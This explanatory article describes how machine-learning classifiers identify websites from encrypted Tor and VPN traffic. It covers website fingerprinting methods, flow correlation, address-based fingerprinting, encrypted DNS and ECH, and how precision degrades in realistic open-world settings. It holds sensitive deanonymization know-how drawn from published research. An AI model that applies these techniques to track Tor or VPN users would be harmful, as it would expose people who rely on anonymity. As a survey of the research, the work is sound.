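# Machine learning traffic analysis of encrypted connections: website fingerprinting, traffic classification and defenses for Tor and VPNs

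## What encryption hides and what an observer still sees

Traffic analysis is the study of who exchanges messages with whom, how much they send and when, without reading the content. It therefore works on encrypted messages as well as unencrypted ones. Computers send data over the internet in small blocks called packets. Encryption scrambles what a packet carries, but the packet still needs a destination address, and anyone along the route can record that address, the packet's size and the time it passes. A *trace* is a record of the sequence of packets in one connection, with their directions, times and, where visible, sizes.

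Traces differ from site to site. A news front page loads dozens of images, scripts and advertisements, while a login page loads very few, and the same page tends to produce a similar trace each time. *Website fingerprinting* uses the trace of an encrypted connection to infer which site or page a user visits. Related methods infer which application is running, which video is playing or what a user is discussing with a chatbot. People who want to hide their browsing from the local network mostly use a virtual private network (VPN), usually run by a company, or Tor, a free network of relays run by volunteers. Both hide the destination from local observers but leave much of the traffic pattern intact. Machine learning programs have become good at recognizing these patterns, but how well they work on real traffic and against deliberate disguise is disputed.

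### From radio signals to web pages

Armies used traffic analysis long before anyone applied it to computer networks. In the First World War, French intercept stations logged the call signs and message volumes of German radio stations, which let them identify combat groups and tell fast-moving cavalry from infantry. In 2001, Dawn Song and colleagues applied the same reasoning to SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login that sends each keystroke as a separate message. The gaps between keystrokes revealed enough about a password to make guessing it about fifty times faster.

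The first attacks on encrypted web browsing, around 2000, identified pages by the sizes of their files. Browsers then commonly fetched each image or text file over its own connection, so an observer could add up the bytes on each connection and compare the list of sizes with those of known pages. In 2002 Andrew Hintz described such an attack on SafeWeb, an encrypting web proxy, and Qixiang Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a large sample of web pages. Newer versions of the web protocol send many files over one lasting connection, which makes individual file sizes harder to distinguish. Researchers then moved to machine learning and added measurements such as traffic direction and the number of packets (Salari, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy Analysis of Oblivious DNS over HTTPS*).

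### One page load by three routes

Suppose someone on a café's Wi-Fi opens a page on a medical website over plain HTTPS, the standard encrypted form of web traffic. The browser first looks up the site's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to that address and begins a handshake in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption protocol. The browser's opening message, the ClientHello, normally contains the site's name in a readable field called Server Name Indication (SNI), because one machine may host many sites and needs the name to select the right one. After the handshake, the requests and pages travel as ciphertext, and the browser repeats the procedure with the other servers that supply images, fonts and advertising. The café therefore learns the site's name, usually from both the DNS lookup and the ClientHello, but not which illness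 the user is reading about, unless the trace reveals it.

A VPN program on the user's device encrypts each whole packet, including its final address, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the VPN company's server. The café and the internet provider see this tunnel as a single stream to one address, with all the page's separate connections combined. The VPN server unwraps the packets and sends them on under its own address, so the company can now see what the internet provider could see before. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, point out that users have to trust this company because it can observe both their identity and their activity.

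Tor uses three relays to keep the user's address separate from the destination. The user's Tor software chooses the relays and builds a *circuit* through them, which it typically keeps for about ten minutes. It wraps the data in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. The first relay, the *guard*, has the user's address but not the destination. The middle relay has only the addresses of its two neighbours. The exit removes the last Tor layer and contacts the website, so it has the destination but not the user's address.

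| Observer | Plain HTTPS | Through a VPN | Through Tor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi operator | The device; the site's address and usually its name; the trace | The device; the VPN server's address; the tunnel's trace | The device; the guard's address; the trace |
| Internet provider | The customer; the site's address and usually its name; the trace | The customer; the VPN server's address; the tunnel's trace | The customer; the guard's address; the trace |
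| VPN company | Not on the route | The user's address; the site's address and usually its name; the trace | Not on the route |
| Tor guard | Not on the route | Not on the route | The user's address; the trace in cells; not the site |
| Tor exit | Not on the route | Not on the route | The site's name and address; the trace; not the user |

If a site does not use HTTPS, the operator of the Tor exit relay can read all traffic to and from it. In 2007 the Swedish researcher Dan Egerstad collected the passwords of more than 100 email accounts connected with foreign embassies this way.

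Tor also disguises sizes by carrying all data in *cells*, messages of a fixed size of about 512 bytes, so a short request and a slice of a photograph look alike. The number of cells stays visible. A one-megabyte page takes roughly 2,000 cells, and a 100-kilobyte page about 200. The guard can count the cells exactly, but the internet provider sees them only indirectly, because several cells share one TLS record, the unit in which TLS encrypts data, and the network cuts the records into packets of at most about 1,460 bytes. Cui and colleagues note that Tor's flow control adds a regular pattern too, since the receiving side sends an acknowledgement for every 50 cells on a stream and every 100 on a circuit.

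### Why length, direction and timing stay exposed

Direction is visible because routers cannot deliver a packet without an address. Timing is visible because a packet passes along the wire at some moment, and only a deliberate delay changes which moment. Length is a question of economy. An encryption program could make every message equally long, but only by filling up the short ones, and ordinary software does not. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the length of a record on the wire is

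record length = content + padding + 22 bytes

with the usual ciphers. The 22 bytes are a header, a type marker and an authentication tag. Padding is optional, and without it a 10,000-byte answer leaves the server as a record of 10,022 bytes. The header states the length in readable form.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, acknowledges in its July 2026 TLS 1.3 specification that attackers can exploit the length and timing of encrypted traffic. It says these attacks are particularly easy when an observer has only a small set of possibilities to tell apart, such as the films on a video server. TLS has no specific defense against them, but it lets an application pad its records or send records that contain only padding, which an observer cannot directly tell from content. The IETF adds that robust defenses will probably reduce performance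 by delaying packets and adding traffic.

TLS 1.3 encrypts each record with a secret key and a nonce, a value that changes with each record and connection. If two people download the same page, or one person downloads it twice, the ciphertexts have nothing in common except their length. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods that classify raw network data, concludes that under TLS 1.3 a program can learn only length from a ciphertext. Many of the methods it reviews assume instead that ciphers are imperfectly random and leave patterns in the encrypted bytes. An observer can also see direction and timing, but gets them from the packets around the ciphertext.

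### Learning from traces

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from a *training set*, a collection of examples labeled with the correct categories. In website fingerprinting, the attacker creates the training set by loading each page of interest many times, over the same kind of connection that the target uses, and labeling each trace with the page that caused it. The classifier then predicts which page most likely caused a new trace.

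Most recent classifiers are *neural networks*, programs that pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. Neural networks are attractive for traffic analysis because they can work from the bare sequence of packets, whereas older methods needed a person to decide in advance what to measure.

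The choice of test matters as much as the choice of program. In a *closed world*, users visit only sites on the attacker's list, which the classifier was trained on, so it never has to reject a visit. In an *open world*, users may also visit sites outside the list, and the classifier must reject those visits. The pages on the list are called *monitored pages*. Real browsing is an open world, and usually most visits are to pages outside the list. The classifier can therefore miss a visit to a monitored page or raise a false alarm over a visit to another page, and closed-world accuracy does not measure how often either error occurs.

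Classifiers can also be used to test the claim about ciphertext. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports an experiment on CSTNET, a collection of TLS 1.3 traffic from applications. The model was given five packets from each connection. The first held the server's part of the handshake, some of it readable, and the other four held mostly encrypted data. The model identified the right application 90.35 percent of the time when the data was intact. Shuffling the contents of the last four packets lowered accuracy only to 89.04 percent, but shuffling the first alone lowered it to 61.14 percent, which shows that the model relied on the handshake. Accuracy was still 60.63 percent when random bytes replaced the contents of all five packets, so a good deal of information must have come from outside the contents.

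### Hiding the site's name

Two technologies now remove the site's name from places where the café could read it. The first is encrypted DNS. DNS over TLS encrypts the browser's lookups but leaves them recognizable as DNS traffic, while DNS over HTTPS mixes them in with ordinary web traffic. With either one, the company that answers the lookups, called the resolver, still sees every name together with the user's address. Oblivious DNS over HTTPS prevents this by sending the lookups through a proxy, which sees the user's address but can't read the lookups. The resolver then receives the names without the user's address.

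Encrypted DNS lookups can also reveal which site a user visits, because loading a page triggers a characteristic series of lookups for the site and everything it embeds. Salari and colleagues ran ten Oblivious DNS clients at different places in a research network and trained neural networks on the encrypted lookups alone. In an open-world test with more than 100 target sites, an observer at the proxy could identify the targets with 94 percent accuracy. The conditions favored the attacker, though. An automated download tool fetched the pages instead of a person using a browser, and the lookups ran over their own port, so they didn't have to be separated from other web traffic. Earlier work suggests that this separation is feasible for DNS over HTTPS.

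The second technology, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides the site's name in the TLS handshake. The browser obtains a public key through DNS and uses it to encrypt the real ClientHello, which contains the site's name. It sends this inside an outer ClientHello that names only the hosting provider. An observer can tell from the handshake which provider the user has contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. *RFC 9849* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), the ECH standard, cautions that ECH alone does not protect the site's identity, since unencrypted DNS lookups or the server's IP address may still reveal it.

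Browsers are well ahead of servers in supporting Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). Firefox, Chrome and the browsers that share Chrome's code support it, though Safari leaves it off by default. Nearly all server support comes from one company, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 13.4 million domains that found 1.1 million with ECH in February 2025, 99.99 percent of them at Cloudflare. Firefox data for April to September 2025 are consistent with this gap between browsers and servers. About one client in five used ECH at least once a day, but only about 180 million handshakes a day used genuine ECH. In more than 60 billion a day, the browser could send only a dummy version of the ECH field.

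These measurements predate both the finished standard and recent software support for ECH. OpenSSL (2026), the encryption library that most servers use, announced in March that its version 4.0 supports ECH, and the widely used web server NGINX added support in version 1.29.4. Feisty Duck's newsletter article *ECH Is Done but Can We Make It Work* (2026) still names Cloudflare as the only provider and predicts that the new OpenSSL will take some years to reach ordinary servers.

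Where ECH is enabled, it usually hides a site's name on the first connection, but later requests can expose it. Hajda and colleagues sent an automated Firefox to 150,778 domains that advertised ECH, and the first connection hid the name in 97.28 percent of cases. On 8.9 percent of the domains, the browser later sent a request to the same site, often to a subdomain beginning with "www" or "cdn", without ECH or without encrypted DNS. When requests for embedded advertisements and scripts are included, 99.74 percent of page loads exposed at least one name. Those names belong mostly to third parties, and the study leaves open whether an observer can use them to identify the site itself.

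### Identifying a site from its addresses

Even if encrypted DNS and ECH worked everywhere, the internet provider would still see the IP addresses that a browser contacts, because it has to deliver the packets. It is hard to identify a site from one address, since hosting companies put many sites behind it. But loading a page involves contacting many addresses, and few other sites may share the same combination.

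In *More Space, Less Privacy?* (2026), Ahmad, Polychronakis and colleagues tested how well the combination of IP addresses a browser contacts identifies a website. From the most popular sites in two public rankings, they kept the roughly 520,000 that were reachable over both versions of the Internet Protocol, IPv4 (whose addresses are scarce) and IPv6 (whose addresses are practically unlimited). From April to August 2024, they loaded each site in Chrome from one university network in the United States and recorded every domain the browser contacted. They then looked up the domains' IP addresses and used the set as the site's fingerprint.

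Rare addresses should count for more than common ones. The researchers therefore gave each domain a weight in bits,

information = −log₂ P,

where P is the share of sites that contact the domain. A domain that half of all sites use is worth one bit, and a domain that a single site in 520,000 uses is worth about 19. An address takes the average weight of the domains behind it. For a new visit, the method adds up the weights of the addresses that match each candidate site and picks the highest total. It needs no machine learning.

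The method identified the right site in 5 to 8 percent of cases when it used only the address of the site's main server. When it used all the addresses, accuracy depended on whether every resource on the page was available over IPv6. About 228,000 sites loaded at least one resource from a server without IPv6, and the method identified about 94 percent of them whether the connection used IPv4 or IPv6. The other 295,000 sites were fully available over IPv6, and the method identified 56 percent of them over IPv4 and 45 percent over IPv6. Across all the sites, accuracy over IPv4 was roughly 72 percent.

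The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because IPv6 has enough addresses for every site to have its own. The results depended on how hosting companies assigned those addresses. Google placed an average of 66 domains behind each IPv6 address, while Amazon placed 1.1. The method identified 16 percent of the fully IPv6-capable sites at Google and 63 percent at Amazon. At Cloudflare, it identified 44 percent of the fully IPv6-capable sites, but 97 percent of the sites that embed something from an IPv4-only server. Cloudflare hosts nearly all the sites that use ECH, so many of those sites get less privacy from encrypting their names than one might expect.

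An internet provider could do better than these figures suggest by combining the addresses with sizes and timing. But the test conditions also made the attack easier. The test was a closed world, although an unusually large one, and it assumed that the observer had already isolated a single visit to a site's front page. The researchers also reconstructed the visits from browser logs and DNS records, and compared them with fingerprints from the same round of measurements. Older fingerprints are less reliable because the addresses change. After 15 days, the address set had changed by less than half for only about 40 percent of sites. An observer can keep the fingerprints current by repeatedly looking up the addresses, and Ahmad and colleagues estimate the size of the database for all 520,000 sites at only 50 to 60 gigabytes.

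This method doesn't work for an observer between the user and the VPN server or Tor guard, because every packet the user sends there goes to the same address. That observer can use only the trace.

### One observation point or two

Website fingerprinting needs one observation point near the user, which can be the Wi-Fi network, the internet provider or the Tor guard. The attacker compares the trace recorded there with examples he has collected himself, and he can recognize only the pages in that collection. *Flow correlation* needs two observation points, one on the user's side of Tor and one on the website's side. The attacker looks for a stream at each point whose volume and timing match. He needs no list of pages because the second point already shows him the destination, and a match links that destination to a user. However, he has to run or watch the right relays or networks while the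 user's circuit passes through them, and Tor is designed to spread circuits across many relays to make that unlikely.

DeepCorr (2018) brought neural networks to this task. It learned from examples how Tor distorts a stream, whereas earlier methods relied on general statistical measures of similarity. In newer work, the attacker also interferes with the traffic. In *ActiveFlowMark*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the speed of connections near the user and trained a neural network to recognize the variation at exits they controlled. On traffic through the live Tor network, it separated altered from unaltered connections with an F1 score of 99.65 percent (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one measure). The score applies only to traffic that reaches such an exit, and the researchers used separate simulations to estimate how often that would happen.

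In September 2024 the German public broadcaster NDR reported that police had watched Tor relays, in some cases for months, and had used timing analysis to identify users, among them a man who helped run a large child abuse forum. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains Tor, replied that it had not seen the underlying documents. As far as it could tell, the man had used an outdated version of the chat program Ricochet that lacked a later protection against discovering a user's guard. Once investigators know the guard, they can ask an internet provider which of its customers connect to it.

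## How a classifier recognizes a website from encrypted traffic

Before training a classifier on labeled example visits, the attacker has to convert each trace into a list of numbers. Published attacks on Tor differ mainly in which numbers they use and what kind of classifier they train on them.

### From example visits to a prediction

*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) introduced a set of traces that several later studies reuse. Ten computers on a university campus opened the home pages of 100 popular sites in Tor Browser, 1,250 times each. They visited each site in rounds of 25 and built new Tor circuits for each round, so the traces covered different versions of each page and different routes through the network. Removing failed loads, and sites with too few successful ones, left 1,000 traces from each of 95 sites.

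During training, the classifier reads a labeled trace and gives each site a probability. A loss function then measures how wrong the answer was. Deep Fingerprinting uses a standard one,

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct site. A hesitant answer of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a confident 0.99 a loss of only 0.01. Training lowers the loss over many passes through the collection. A classifier can also reduce its loss by memorizing the examples, which is of no use on new traces. This failure is called overfitting, and researchers check for it by testing the finished classifier on traces that they kept out of the training.

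For each new trace, the classifier produces one probability per site. In a closed world, it picks the site with the highest probability. In an open world, the attacker also sets a confidence threshold. Suppose the top candidate is a medical site with a probability of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier labels the trace as a visit to that site. With a threshold of 0.9, it labels the trace as a visit to an unmonitored page. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed visits.

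Sirinam and Juarez tested Deep Fingerprinting on 9,500 visits to their 95 monitored sites and one visit each to 20,000 others. It flagged 95.7 percent of the monitored visits and 0.7 percent of the rest, or about 9,090 correct reports and 140 false alarms. A report counted as correct if the visit was to any monitored site, even if the classifier named the wrong one. Nearly a third of the visits in this test went to monitored sites. In real browsing that fraction is far lower, so false alarms make up a larger share of the reports.

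The test also assumed that the attacker had already separated one page load from the other traffic on the connection. A Tor guard can do this fairly easily because it can tell which circuit each cell belongs to. But an internet provider sees all the user's circuits mixed together in one encrypted connection.

### Three ways to write down a trace

In a very small hypothetical page load, the browser sends one cell to request a page and receives two in reply. It then sends one cell to request an image, which arrives in four cells, the last of them late. The eight cells pass the observer 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.3 seconds after the recording starts. Researchers have represented traces like this in three main ways.

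| Representation | The invented trace | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction sequence | +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | The order of outgoing (+1) and incoming (−1) cells | All timing |
| Signed times | +0.1, −0.4, −0.5, +0.6, −1.2, −1.3, −1.4, −2.3 | Order, direction and the time of each cell | Nothing that an observer can see of the cells |
| Counts per one-second slot | Outgoing: 2, 0, 0; incoming: 2, 3, 1 | The volume in each direction and its rough timing | The order and exact times of cells within a slot |

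None of the three includes size, because Tor's cells are all the same length. Sirinam and Juarez tried adding the lengths of the packets that carry the cells, but accuracy did not noticeably improve.

Signed times keep the most information, but they also include random network delays. If congestion delays the fourth cell by 0.2 seconds, its entry changes from +0.6 to +0.8, while the direction sequence and the counts stay the same. An extra incoming cell at 0.2 seconds shifts seven of the eight entries in the direction sequence one place to the right, so a program that compares the sequences position by position finds several differences. The extra cell changes only one of the counts, from 2 to 3.

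### Features chosen by hand

Older attacks reduced each trace to summary measurements, called features, that a researcher had selected. In *k-fingerprinting*, Hayes and Danezis (2015) ranked 150 features, mostly from earlier attacks, by how much each helped to separate 100 sites. The number of incoming packets ranked first, and the shares of incoming and outgoing packets were always among the top five. In the invented trace, these values are 6 incoming cells, 75 percent incoming and 25 percent outgoing.

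Features that describe packet order also ranked high. One counts the packets that precede each outgoing packet, which gives 0 and 3 for the invented trace. The spread of these counts ranked fourth and their average seventh. Statistics on the time between packets ranked only between 40th and 70th. Many features overlapped, and a classifier using only the best 30 was nearly as accurate as one using all 150.

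The k-fingerprinting attack feeds these features to a *random forest*, a large group of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a trace, such as whether it has more than 2,000 incoming packets, until the trace reaches an endpoint, or leaf. In a closed world, the trees vote on the site. For an open world, Hayes and Danezis instead used the list of leaves, one per tree, as the trace's fingerprint. If a forest of five trees sends one trace to leaves 3, 7, 2, 9 and 4 and another to leaves 3, 7, 5, 9 and 4, the fingerprints differ in only one place, and the traces probably come from the same site.

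The classifier compares a new fingerprint with all the stored ones and finds the *k* closest, where *k* is the letter in the attack's name. It reports a monitored page only if all *k* neighbors have the same label. *k* therefore acts as a confidence threshold, and raising it reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

This classifier also needed training examples of pages the attacker was not monitoring. In a test with 100 monitored and 5,000 unmonitored pages, a version trained only on monitored pages raised false alarms on 75 percent of visits to unmonitored pages. Adding 1,500 unmonitored pages to the training data reduced that to 1.3 percent, while the share of visits to monitored pages that it identified correctly fell only from 90 to 88 percent.

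CUMUL, which Andriy Panchenko and colleagues published in 2016, uses a running total. It adds the length of each outgoing packet and subtracts the length of each incoming one. If every cell in the invented trace counts as one unit, the totals are

+1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4.

The curve of the running total falls as data arrives and rises with each request. Its last value shows the overall balance of traffic, and the path to it shows the order. If the browser had sent both requests before receiving anything, the curve would have begun +1, +2 and still ended at −4. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between groups of examples, then learns to separate the curves of different sites. CUMUL therefore captures order and volume without a long list of features, but the researcher still has to decide that a running total is the right summary.

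### Letting a network find the patterns

Deep Fingerprinting removed that decision by taking only the direction sequence as input and letting training determine which patterns in it matter. Kota Abe and Shigeki Goto had already trained a neural network on directions in 2016, and Vera Rimmer and colleagues had tested several types of network on a larger scale. Deep Fingerprinting was deeper than Rimmer's comparable network and used more techniques from image recognition.

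Those programs are *convolutional networks*. A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. A filter with the weights +1, −1, −1 responds most strongly to one outgoing cell followed by two incoming ones. On the direction sequence of the invented trace it produces

3, −1, −1, 3, 1, 1.

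The two 3s mark the places where at least two cells of reply follow a request. The same filter would find this pattern anywhere in a longer trace. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to detect patterns that help tell the sites apart.

A *pooling* step then keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood. If the six values above are pooled in groups of three, the result is 3, 3, which still shows both requests but not their exact positions. This helps because two loads of the same page rarely match cell for cell. The next layer applies new filters to the pooled output, so it can respond to combinations such as a short reply followed by a long one, and each further layer covers a longer stretch of the trace. Similarly, in image classifiers, early layers typically detect edges and later ones whole objects. The final layers of Deep Fingerprinting weight the detected patterns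 and combine them into a probability for each site.

Sirinam and Juarez made one change to the usual design for images so that it would work on traffic. Many image networks replace negative values with zero after each convolution. Incoming cells are negative numbers in the direction sequence, so doing this in the first layers could erase much of the information about them. In those layers, they therefore used a function that lets negative values through.

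### Adding time

Directions alone omit the pauses in a page load, such as the wait before the last cell of the invented trace. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed timing as too noisy because Tor circuits vary in speed. Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues (2019), in *Tik-Tok*, tested that assumption by giving the Deep Fingerprinting network signed times instead of directions. They trained and tested on different circuits, so the network could not succeed by recognizing a particular circuit's speed.

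Timing is informative but adds little to what direction already reveals. On the 95 sites, a network that received only the times identified 96.5 percent of the traces. Directions alone gave 98.4 percent, as did signed times, which combine the two. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the raw times with eight kinds of summary feature that they had designed, accuracy fell to 84.3 percent.

Timing helped more with onion services, sites that are reachable only through Tor. On 538 of these sites, with 77 traces each, accuracy was about 53 percent with directions, 65 percent with signed times and 66 percent with times alone. This test was harder because it had more than five times as many sites and far fewer examples of each.

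However, exact packet times depend on the network's bandwidth, and *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) found that Tik-Tok lost considerable accuracy when the bandwidth changed. The paper's attack, Robust Fingerprinting, instead counts the packets in each time slot. It arranges the counts in two rows, one for outgoing and one for incoming packets, and a convolutional network processes them like a small image. The network's filters can cover both rows at once, so they can detect a slot with many replies just after a slot with many requests.

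Shen and colleagues chose this representation by measuring how much each candidate reveals about the site:

information = H(site) − H(site | features).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the site before the attacker sees the trace, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. With 95 equally likely sites, the attacker starts with log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits of uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues had estimated with the same kind of measure that the per-second packet counts together reveal 6.56 bits, almost enough to identify the site. They got the same estimate for traces with dummy packets added. Shen and colleagues also found that two padding defenses barely reduced what these counts reveal but disturbed the packet-by-packet sequences much more.

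Very narrow slots are mostly empty and make the method sensitive to small delays again, while very wide ones merge different stages of the page load. Long delays also weaken the method because they push packets into later slots.

### Several views of a trace, or only part of one

Each of these representations discards something or keeps too much noise, and a network can take in more than one. *LASERBEAK* (Mathews, Holland and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes in several representations of the same trace in parallel, as channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a color photograph. *Tor Traffic Analysis* (Holland, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter adapted from the Laserbeak paper, lists channels such as signed times, running totals, gaps between packets and recent sending rates. Holland found that using more than three or four channels tended to cause overfitting.

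Laserbeak also adds *attention*, the mechanism behind large language models. A convolution compares neighboring cells, so the network combines information from distant parts of a trace only after many layers. Attention compares every segment of the trace directly with every other and combines them, weighted by their relevance to each other. It can therefore link a request near the beginning to a burst of data much later. *Hybrid CNN SSM Model for Robust Multi Tab Website Fingerprinting over Tor* describes Laserbeak as a network in the style of Deep Fingerprinting with attention modules added, so the convolutions still detect local patterns.

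All these attacks wait for a page to load and then classify the whole trace. But the attacker cannot see when loading ends, so they record for a fixed time or up to a fixed number of packets. Deng, Li and Xu (2024) tested one such limit on 10,000 popular sites in *Robust and Reliable Early-Stage Website Fingerprinting Attacks via Spatial-Temporal Distribution Analysis*. About 5 percent of the sites exceeded it, so the recording would miss part of the page. More than 58 percent needed less than half the time or half the packets, so the recording could continue into unrelated traffic.

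Holmes, an attack by Deng and colleagues, is designed to identify a site while the page is still loading. To train it, they cut the ends off complete traces, choosing where to cut based on how early each site could be recognized. They estimated this with SHAP, a method that measures how much each part of an input contributes to a classifier's answer. The network learns to map every trace, complete or cut, to a point in an abstract space, so that traces of the same site lie close together and traces of different sites lie far apart. Each site is represented by a center and a radius that covers its typical traces.

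During an attack, Holmes repeatedly converts the traffic recorded so far into a point. It names a site when

distance to the site's center ≤ the site's radius,

and otherwise goes on recording. The radius thus serves as a separate confidence threshold for each site. If time runs out, Holmes accepts a point slightly outside a radius, on the assumption that the site has changed since training, and treats anything farther away as unmonitored. Deng and colleagues tested it on traffic from 80 popular onion services, recorded in August 2023 and April 2024. Of the visits that Holmes attributed to a monitored site, 85.19 percent were correct, and on average it had seen only 21.71 percent of the page load.

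### Laboratory scores from 2015 to 2026

Dominik Herrmann and colleagues ran the first test of website fingerprinting on Tor in 2009. They identified only 3 percent of visits to 775 sites because their method relied on packet lengths, which Tor's fixed-size cells made useless. Two years later, Panchenko and colleagues reached 55 percent on the same data with new features based on traffic volume and direction. The table gives closed-world accuracy for later attacks on Tor traffic without added defenses.

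| Attack | Test collection | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | 100 sites, 90 traces each | 91% | Hayes and Danezis |
| CUMUL | The same | 91% | Hayes and Danezis |
| k-fingerprinting | 95 sites, 1,000 traces each | 95.5% | Sirinam and Juarez |
| CUMUL | The same | 97.3% | Sirinam and Juarez |
| Deep Fingerprinting | The same | 98.3% | Sirinam and Juarez |
| Tik-Tok | The same | 98.4% | Rahman and colleagues |
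| Robust Fingerprinting | The same | Over 98% | Shen and colleagues |
| Holland's attention model | 95 sites, 200 traces each | 95.6% | Holland |

On the 2018 collection, Deep Fingerprinting beat CUMUL by one percentage point, so CUMUL's hand-made summary of the traffic already contained nearly all the information needed to tell these 95 sites apart. Both reached 90 percent accuracy with 50 examples per site, while k-fingerprinting needed about 250. Deep Fingerprinting's practical advantage was that it trained in about an hour on a consumer graphics card, while CUMUL took 57 hours on an ordinary processor.

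Since 2018, scores on undefended traffic have been too high to rise much, and newer designs improve on older ones mainly when the traffic is defended. Holland's lower figure comes from a harder dataset, recorded in late 2021, with ten pages from each site instead of only the home page. Deep Fingerprinting scored 95.4 percent on the same dataset and Tik-Tok 94.8 percent, so using several channels and attention made almost no difference on undefended traffic.

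A 2026 replication shows how much these scores depend on which traces are collected. In *Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting*, a student project at Stanford University, Fung, Swisher and colleagues trained the network on the original 2018 traces and got 96.1 percent accuracy. They then recorded 90,338 new traces from 95 popular sites in March 2026, trained the same design on them and got 48.0 percent. Random guessing would give about 1 percent.

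The drop does not show that websites have become twice as hard to recognize, because the way the students collected their data may also have lowered accuracy. They used an automated Firefox connected to Tor instead of Tor Browser, and ran up to 30 Tor programs at once on one machine. They recorded packets and estimated the cells from them. At first they counted every packet as a cell, including empty acknowledgements, and accuracy was 37 percent. Correcting this raised it to 48 percent, but 28.8 percent of their estimated cells were still outgoing, compared with 15.5 percent in the 2018 data. The new traces were also much shorter, with a median of 1,135 cells instead of 4,022, which may reflect changes in how sites load.

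When Fung and colleagues trained the network on one collection and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to about 1 percent in both directions. They conclude that the network learns patterns specific to one time and place. Eight years of changes to the sites and the different recording methods would explain some of the loss. But accuracy no better than random guessing could also mean that the site labels in the two collections did not correspond, and the paper does not explain how the students matched them.

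### Why sites produce different traces

The patterns that these classifiers use come from the way browsers load pages. A browser first requests the page's main file, which lists the style sheets, scripts, fonts and images that the page needs. It then requests those files, and some of the scripts load more. Two sites rarely use the same number of files with the same sizes, and most of the data flows toward the user, so the number of incoming cells varies from site to site. Hayes and Danezis give this as the reason this count was their most useful feature.

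The order in which files load also helps identify a page. A browser cannot request an image before it has received the file that names it, so requests and replies alternate in a pattern that depends on the page's structure. Servers also respond at different speeds and determine the order in which they send their files. After Panchenko's 2011 attack, Tor's developers made the browser randomize the order of some requests, but this can only rearrange requests that the browser is already able to make. Hayes and Danezis used traces recorded with this protection in place, and order was still among the most useful things to measure.

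Much of this structure appears early in a page load. Hayes and Danezis ranked the numbers of incoming and outgoing packets among the first thirty 19th and 20th, and the same counts for the last thirty 50th and 55th. This early structure also lets Holmes work with partial traces.

Some sites are much easier to recognize than others. Deng and colleagues found that their classifier, Holmes, places sites with similar content or of a similar type closer together in its learned feature space, which makes them easier to confuse. Onion services as a group stand out from ordinary websites. When Hayes and Danezis monitored 30 onion services, their classifier mistook only 16 of 84,000 ordinary pages for one of the 30 and correctly identified 81 percent of visits to the onion services.

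## How well website fingerprinting works on real Tor traffic

When Sirinam and Juarez tested Deep Fingerprinting in an open world, nearly a third of the visits went to monitored pages. A person who uses Tor for ordinary browsing might open such a page once in a thousand visits, or never. Laboratory scores also come from automated browsers, whose traffic may be easier to recognize than a person's. Since 2022, two research groups have run tests with genuine Tor traffic and disagree about how serious the threat is.

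### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three rates describe how a classifier performs in an open world. *Recall* is the share of monitored visits that it assigns to the right page. The *wrong-positive rate* is the share of monitored visits that it assigns to a different monitored page. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unmonitored visits that it reports as monitored. An attacker also needs to know the classifier's *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct. Precision depends on how often users open monitored pages.

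Wang (2020), in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, built this dependence into a measure called r-precision:

r-precision = recall / (recall + wrong-positive rate + r × false-positive rate),

where r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored visit. The denominator adds up all the reports that the classifier makes per monitored visit. Only the false-positive rate is multiplied by r, because only false positives come from unmonitored visits. Earlier researchers had usually calculated precision from the raw counts in their test sets. Those sets often held similar numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, so the results applied only to users who spend about half their time on monitored pages.

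Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, tested Deep Fingerprinting against genuine background traffic. They report a recall of 92.2 percent, with a precision of 98.7 percent at r = 1 and 95.6 percent at r = 10. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34 percent and a wrong-positive rate of about 0.9 percent. Dividing the recall by each precision gives the denominators of the precision formula, 0.934 and 0.964, which differ by nine times the false-positive rate. With these rates, the same formula gives the precision when monitored visits are rarer.

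| r | Base rate | False alarms per 100 monitored visits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 3 | 95.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 34 | about 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 337 | about 21% |

The rows for r = 100 and r = 1,000 are extrapolated from the rounded figures in Shadbeh and colleagues' paper, and they assume that the attacker keeps the same confidence threshold. At r = 1,000, there are 100,000 other visits for every 100 monitored ones. From these visits, the classifier produces about 92 correct reports, one that names the wrong monitored page, and 337 false alarms.

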